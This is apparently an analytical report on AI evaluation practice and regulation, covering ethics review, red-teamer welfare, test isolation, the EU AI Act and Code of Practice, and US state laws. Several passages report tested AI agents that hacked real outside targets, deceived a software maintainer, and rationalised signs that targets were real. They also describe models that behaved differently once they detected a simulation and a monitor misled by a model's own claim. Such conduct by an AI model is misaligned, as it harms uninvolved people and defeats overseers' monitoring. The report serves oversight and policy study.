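| Main changes | Tighter network controls, more monitoring and a central team for incidents | No internet access by default, checks before each run, live monitoring and rules for outside testers | Internet access only with a justification, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable |
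| Outside review | METR and Redwood Research, covering July 7 to 13 | METR, for eight weeks with a possible extension | Planned with METR |

OpenAI chose the dates that its outside review would cover, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates exclude the June 27 warning, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why the test continued. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

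### What ethics review misses

Ethics committees that review research on people ask what participants will know, what risks they face and how researchers will protect their data. The University of Vienna's communication department, for example, has researchers fill in a questionnaire and sends medium-risk and high-risk projects to the university's ethics committee.

A hacking test could easily pass through such a system unexamined, because the evaluator has no participants to declare. The software maintainer in AISI's incident was as much a target of deception as the Reddit users, although no researcher had planned it. A committee could catch more of these cases by also asking whom the AI could reach if the safeguards failed, and who would tell those people.

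A company that experiments on its own users may also have no independent committee to review the study. In 2014 Facebook faced criticism for secretly changing thousands of people's newsfeeds to see how this affected their moods. According to Swissinfo, the company later admitted that it had conducted the study in the wrong way.

Ethics review is patchy even among academics. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Studies that didn't mention review may still have had it, and collecting old posts is much less intrusive than arguing with people under a false name. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView make the same distinction. They say they are happy to help researchers who ask first, and they contrasted the Zurich study with OpenAI's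 use of a downloaded copy of the forum's posts to test persuasion.

### Protecting red teamers

Red teamers agree to take part, but they may not know what they are agreeing to. Someone testing the meal planner might spend a week posing as a teenager with an eating disorder and reading replies that encourage starvation. An evaluator could put Schwartz and colleagues' call for psychological support into practice with a few specific terms:

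- Describe the material, with examples, before testers sign up.
- Let testers refuse a topic or stop a session without losing pay or future work.
- Limit the hours each person spends on disturbing material, and rotate the worst topics.
- Pay for counselling, and make sure that the confidentiality agreement allows testers to discuss the work with a counsellor.
- Check on testers when the work ends and again some weeks later.

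Some of these terms would also improve the results. A distressed tester who feels unable to stop may quietly choose easier attacks, which would make the system look safer than it is. If testers can stop openly, the evaluator can record the abandoned goals and reassign them. Prizes for successful attacks discourage testers from stopping.

Programs can do some of the work, but people still have to check a sample of the judge's decisions. Evaluators can also replace disturbing material with something harmless, as NIST did with its television spoilers, although this somewhat reduces construct validity.

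### Isolation or realism?

Strict isolation is the surest way to protect outsiders, who gain nothing directly from a test and never agreed to its risks. The case for open conditions is that isolation can hide what evaluators most need to know. AISI allowed internet access because capable attackers have it and because agents needed to download tools. It then saw deception more severe than it had anticipated. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. An obviously artificial network may also let a model detect that it is being tested.

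However, a realistic accident makes a poor experiment. In July Anthropic reported that its newest model had stopped its attack on realizing that the target was real, and cautiously took this as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better. When its researchers later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking most of the time, so the stop in the real case had been lucky.

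Anthropic then built simulations of the incidents, which it could repeat without risk to outsiders. In one, it found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so these tests can't show whether those models would attack a target they believed to be real.

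Evaluators can reduce the conflict between realism and the need for consent and safety by starting with an isolated test environment and opening only the connections that the research question requires. If agents need to download tools, for example, evaluators can provide copies on a closed network. Several other safeguards also protect people and improve the evidence.

| Safeguard | How it protects people | How it improves the evidence | What it cannot do |
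|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the network before each run | Prevents accidental access | Evaluators know which conditions they tested | Stop a model that finds a new way out |
| Checking that the task is solvable | Gives agents less reason to look elsewhere | A failure reflects the model's ability, not a broken test | Guarantee good behaviour: some of AISI's agents went out of bounds in solvable tasks |
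| Stating the limits as instructions | Tells the model which targets are forbidden | A violation is easier to interpret | Show what a model does without instructions |
| Live monitoring that can stop a run | Limits the damage | Shows exactly when the model crossed a line | Show how the run would have ended |

The third safeguard takes almost no effort. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence can be false, as it was in Anthropic's incidents. Researchers then had to work out whether the models had believed it, and Anthropic's answer changed. In July the company mainly blamed the faulty set-up, but by September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away signs that the targets were real.

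Live monitoring needs to cover a model's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. But a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it relied on the model's claim that nothing was real. Evaluators should report stopped runs separately, since counting them as failed attempts would make a dangerous model look less capable.

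Researchers studying persuasion can ask for consent without revealing everything. Murphy and Greene, two psychologists whose work Swissinfo describes, accept that researchers may sometimes disguise a study's exact purpose, provided that people know they are taking part in research and agree to the use of their data. With the moderators' permission, a team could invite forum members to a three-month study in which some replies would come from AI, without saying which ones. The team could randomly assign posts to receive replies from AI or from paid human writers, which would also fix the weak comparison in the Zurich experiment. The volunteers would probably be warier than unsuspecting users. To see how much this mattered, the team could ask them afterwards which replies they had thought were AI and check whether those replies had received fewer deltas.

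## What laws and official guidance require, and whether disclosure rules work

Most of the safeguards and reporting practices described so far are optional. An evaluator who skips preregistration or doesn't report a red team's stopping rule seldom breaks a law. The main exceptions are legal duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and the European Union's are the most detailed.

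### What the EU asks of a test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could reach a whole society. Their providers must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and conduct and document adversarial testing, which includes red teaming. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the other main duties as assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack. A small company that builds a meal planner on somebody else's model would normally have no duties under this article.

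The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) mentions validity and reproducibility, which Article 55 does not. It calls for evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour" and divides this into three requirements.

| Requirement | What it means in the Code | Some ways to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of flaws in method that could undermine them | Large enough samples, repeated runs, blinded annotators, close reading of outputs |
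| External validity | Results can serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment" | A description of the test environment and how it differs from real use |
| Reproducibility | Others can get "consistent model evaluation results" from the same inputs, code and conditions | Independent repetition, public tools, or secure release of data and code to the EU's AI Office |

The Code's concept of reproducibility suits automated tests, in which another team can send the same prompts to the same model. For an uplift trial, the most sensible reading is that other researchers should be able to reanalyse the saved data. A developer can meet the requirement without publishing anything, because the secure release to the AI Office is a form of controlled disclosure.

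Construct validity is missing from the list, so a developer could argue that even the three-word gluten script meets all three requirements. The AI Office could reply that the script is a flaw in method, but it would have a stronger case if the Code explicitly required tests to measure what the developer claims they measure. The definition of external validity is also narrow, since it covers how the model behaves outside the test but not what people do with its answers.

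The Code lists ways of showing rigour only as examples, and preregistration is not among them. A developer can therefore choose its analysis after seeing the results and still argue that it followed the Code.

### What goes to the regulator and what the public sees

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. The report covers all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk. It also describes how the company ran and scored each test, what it did to bring out the model's full ability, and how the scores compare with human scores. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

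The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show a reader what kind of test was run, but too few to check whether the judge marked the outputs correctly. The AI Office can ask for more than five, and in most cases it should. If a judge is wrong about 5% of outputs, five random samples have only a 23% chance of including a mistake, and the AI Office would need 59 samples to raise that chance to 95%.

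The public gets much less information. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies must publish summaries with "high-level descriptions" of their risk assessments and safeguards. The article counts this as progress, because some developers had published no safety framework and many of the documents released with models contained no safety evaluations.

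The Code also requires outside evaluators for most new models. A company can do without them if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. It must then explain in its report why it used none. An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the company financially or operationally and the company does not control its conclusions. The definition doesn't specify how much income from a company makes an evaluator financially dependent on it, so it is unclear whether a laboratory that earns 40% of its income from one developer would qualify.

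The Code is more precise about time and publication. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. By comparison, SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026, including a weekend. When outsiders test a model after its release, the company may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when publishing them would increase the risk. It also may not retaliate against the testers for publishing if they follow certain rules of conduct. The provisions on outside evaluation before release don't limit how long a company can delay publication, although a bad result would matter most to the company then.

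### What the Commission can enforce

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider that signs can show it complies with the Act by following the Code. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, but Article 55 still binds any company whose models meet the definition, and one that hasn't signed must prove compliance another way.

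The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also demand information, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

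For the quality of evaluations, the most useful power is access to the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how this works:

1. The Commission adopts a decision that states what access it wants, for what purpose and by when. This can include source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and everything that the company's own employees can reach.
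2. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests, usually from an open call.
3. It can make the company switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the evaluators are testing.
4. If it finds a likely breach and the danger is urgent, it can keep the model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

The rules on experts fill two of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts from at least the previous 12 months, including those that have ended. It must also consider contracts with other AI companies, including competitors. But it may still appoint someone who has these ties, and the 12-month minimum is shorter than the 48 months that the journal *PNAS* uses.

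Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI, but the Commission seems in no hurry to use them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases that discussions don't resolve. This approach may fix problems faster than a lawsuit would. But the discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office has ever rejected an evaluation as too weak.

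### What American states ask for

California's SB 53 requires companies to tell the public about their tests but sets no standard for the tests themselves. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer must publish a transparency report. For developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the report must cover their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public reporting with the EU's rules, under which the disclosures go to regulators.

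Under California's SB 53, a developer can meet the requirement to disclose the involvement of outside evaluators by reporting that it used none. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires summaries of the developer's risk assessments. A developer could presumably report that a red team found no serious problems without giving the number of attempts, the hours worked or the definition of a violation. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, which is their policy for managing catastrophic risks, but they may redact trade secrets and security details.

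A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to undergo third-party audits.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a stronger clause on testing, which required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but amendments made after it passed brought it closer to California's law, so the clause is better read as a model for other legislators than as a settled duty. Complying with it would take little extra work, since a developer that can't describe its own test well enough for someone to repeat it probably can't interpret the result either.

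Two California bills introduced in 2025 concerned AI auditors and certifiers. Under AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with the state, and the public would have a way to report their misconduct. Under SB 813, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI systems. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

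### What the government institutes agree on

Laws that call for good evaluations leave it to others to define what a good evaluation is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Kenya, works on this. The members met in San Diego in late 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* then reported what they agreed on.

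The members agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for before running it, describe their methods and choices, report how uncertain the results are, and check the transcripts for faults. Evaluations should be "in principle, repeatable", and reports should let others replicate the results and the analysis. They also want each evaluation described separately, which makes it harder to hide a bad result in an average.

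The members had not settled how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, what an evaluator with little money should do first, or how flexible a report template should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but not on how to do it. A meal planner with its own hidden instructions and ingredient database is one such system.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned part of this consensus into a non-binding best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The document gives detailed instructions for automated tests, in which a program marks the answers, and mainly covers tests of what a model can do.

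An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score on the same questions will overstate the model's ability. One of the network's most useful suggestions is to avoid this by setting aside a few questions for initial experiments, using 70–80% to refine the prompts, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. This removes the bias but makes the score less precise. On a benchmark with 80 questions, only about 20 would remain for the final test, and the standard error of a score near 50% would rise from under 6 percentage points to about 11. The network says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

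The document also describes preregistration as best practice, but defines it more weakly than scientists usually do. Evaluators are to document, review and approve their experiments and draft reports before they start work on the model. The definition doesn't require them to publish the plan, so readers would have to trust that it came first.

Much of the document builds on AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks, which is also voluntary and was released as a draft in January 2026. The network takes three aims for test design from it: comparable results, conditions that resemble real use, and reasonable cost. These aims can conflict. A prompt that suits one model badly shows little about what that model can do, even if giving every model the same prompt looks fair. The network says that answers should always be marked the same way, but that prompts may differ if the aim is to find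 each model's best performance. This would support ARC Prize's decision to publish two scores for GPT-6 Astra.

### Which tests the rules reach

The network's document excludes red teaming, whether manual or automated, tests of how a model tends to behave, and uplift trials, for which it refers readers to RAND's suggestions. It also excludes tests of AI agents, though the network notes that much of its advice applies to them and that AI 800-2 discusses them in more depth.

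| Document | Status | Benchmarks | Red teaming | Uplift trials | Field tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Covered by the general duty to evaluate | Compulsory | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, but an accepted way to comply with the Act | Must be rigorous | Must be rigorous | Optional, but must be rigorous | Appear mainly as monitoring after release |
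| California's SB 53 | Binding | Summary of results, if part of a risk assessment | The same | The same | The same |
| Network's best practice | Advice | Detailed instructions | Excluded | Excluded | Not covered |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Advice | Detailed instructions | Not its subject | Not its subject | Not its subject |

The guidance is weakest on red teaming, the only method that Article 55 makes compulsory. Article 55 requires red teaming to reflect "standardised protocols", but the institutes' most detailed advice leaves it out. None of these documents specifies how many hours a red team should work or whether testers should stop after a success.

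The Code's three requirements for rigour apply to model evaluations but may not cover field studies. The Code suggests surveys, interviews and community consultations for learning how models affect people, and user feedback and collaboration with academics for monitoring a model after release. A company can reasonably classify a survey of its users as monitoring, and could then rely on a badly worded questionnaire that would not be acceptable as an evaluation. The AI Office could close this gap by applying the same requirements to any study that a company cites as evidence that a risk is acceptable.

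### Do disclosure rules change what companies do?

A disclosure rule could fail because companies don't disclose more, or because they disclose more without testing any better. Most of the evidence concerns only how much they disclose.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers revised their questions and added companies that disclose little. The scores predate the Commission's enforcement powers, so they are poor evidence about binding rules, but they suggest that public pressure alone does not keep making companies more open.

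Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score the frameworks in which 12 developers set out their safety promises. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for an industry this young, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

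| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last row, which covers how a company sets limits on risk and measures against them, has the lowest ceiling. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but even the best offer less to copy on measurement. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" that nobody can measure.

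These scores rate documents, and a company may test more or less carefully than its framework promises. They record whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and different reviewers might score the same sentence differently. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

Their most important finding for lawmakers is that the companies keep a lot of discretion. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Some commitments became weaker in later versions, without a clear reason. According to Stelling and colleagues, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. But a company that has promised only to "consider" a pause can hardly violate that promise. The law may therefore encourage companies to promise less,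 unless it also sets a minimum for what frameworks must contain.

More specific wording makes it possible to check companies' tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with the Code's requirement to bring out a model's full ability. The Code names techniques such as giving the model more computing time, better tools or further training, so an outsider can look for each one in a company's report, which would be impossible with a duty to test "as appropriate". The comparison records, for example, flexible limits on the number of tokens in hacking tests.

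Reed and colleagues' scores provide only a baseline for judging the effect of STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, because all three reports they examined predate the standard. Scoring the same companies' newer reports would show whether disclosure has improved, but not whether STREAM caused the improvement.

The best evidence that disclosure rules can work comes from journals, and it favours rules that someone enforces. Brodeur and colleagues found that data sharing improved quickly once journals appointed editors to check the files. Such a journal may not publish a paper if the author doesn't send the data. The AI Office has less leverage when a model is released, because it receives the report when the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter version first and the full report up to 15 business days later, so customers may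 have used the model for three weeks before an official reads how the company tested it.

### Are binding standards premature?

Some people think governments should not yet make evaluation standards compulsory. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, which technology companies had strongly opposed. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, he said the bill overreached and applied stringent standards to basic functions of AI. Some researchers who want much better evaluations are also cautious. The paper with the 33 guidelines for AI trials recommends expert review and pilot tests before anyone bases policy on the guidelines.

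The case against writing specific tests into law is strongest for tests that involve people. A law regulating red teaming today would have to specify what counts as a successful attack, the number of attempts and the judge, although different choices can reverse which of two models looks safer. Any choice would also be easy to exploit. If the law required an attack success rate below 5%, a developer could pass by hiring a less skilled team or giving it less time. Staff who might have looked for new dangers would instead spend their time producing the required number. Companies that had built their procedures around a bad test would also have a reason to resist replacing it.

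The institutes' open questions support this argument, although the institutes do not oppose regulation. A parliament is unlikely to write a good report template if ten members with their own testing teams can't agree on one.

Waiting for stronger evidence also carries risks. An earlier analysis by the California State Assembly quotes a warning that waiting could leave society unprepared if AI's abilities suddenly improve, while acting on limited evidence may produce measures that turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary". The methods are also unlikely to mature without data, most of which companies hold. It is hard to settle whether a red team's skill or a model's weakness explains a result while developers don't report how long their red teams worked.

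Many useful duties don't depend on mature evaluation methods. Whichever test a company runs, it can keep a full record and the transcripts, let a regulator see them, and say who paid the evaluator. These duties don't require agreement on how to measure danger, and they make a bad test easier to recognize. Critics are right, however, that the methods aren't mature enough to set fixed pass marks for red teaming.

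The Code calls for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", so that it does not tie companies to today's methods. A company must also update its report if evaluation methods improve materially, or if new developments undermine the external validity of its tests. But nobody can be sure what the state of the art in red teaming is, so a company can defend almost any serious effort and the Commission would struggle to prove a breach in court. The institutes could help by publishing guidance on red teaming and uplift trials as detailed as their advice on benchmarks. Courts and regulators could then refer to it, and the institutes could revise it without a new law.

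Box-ticking is easiest when a company knows in advance what an inspector will check. The Commission could wait until it receives each report, then pick one test and use its access powers to have independent experts rerun it. Developers would have to do every test properly because they would not know which one the Commission would pick.
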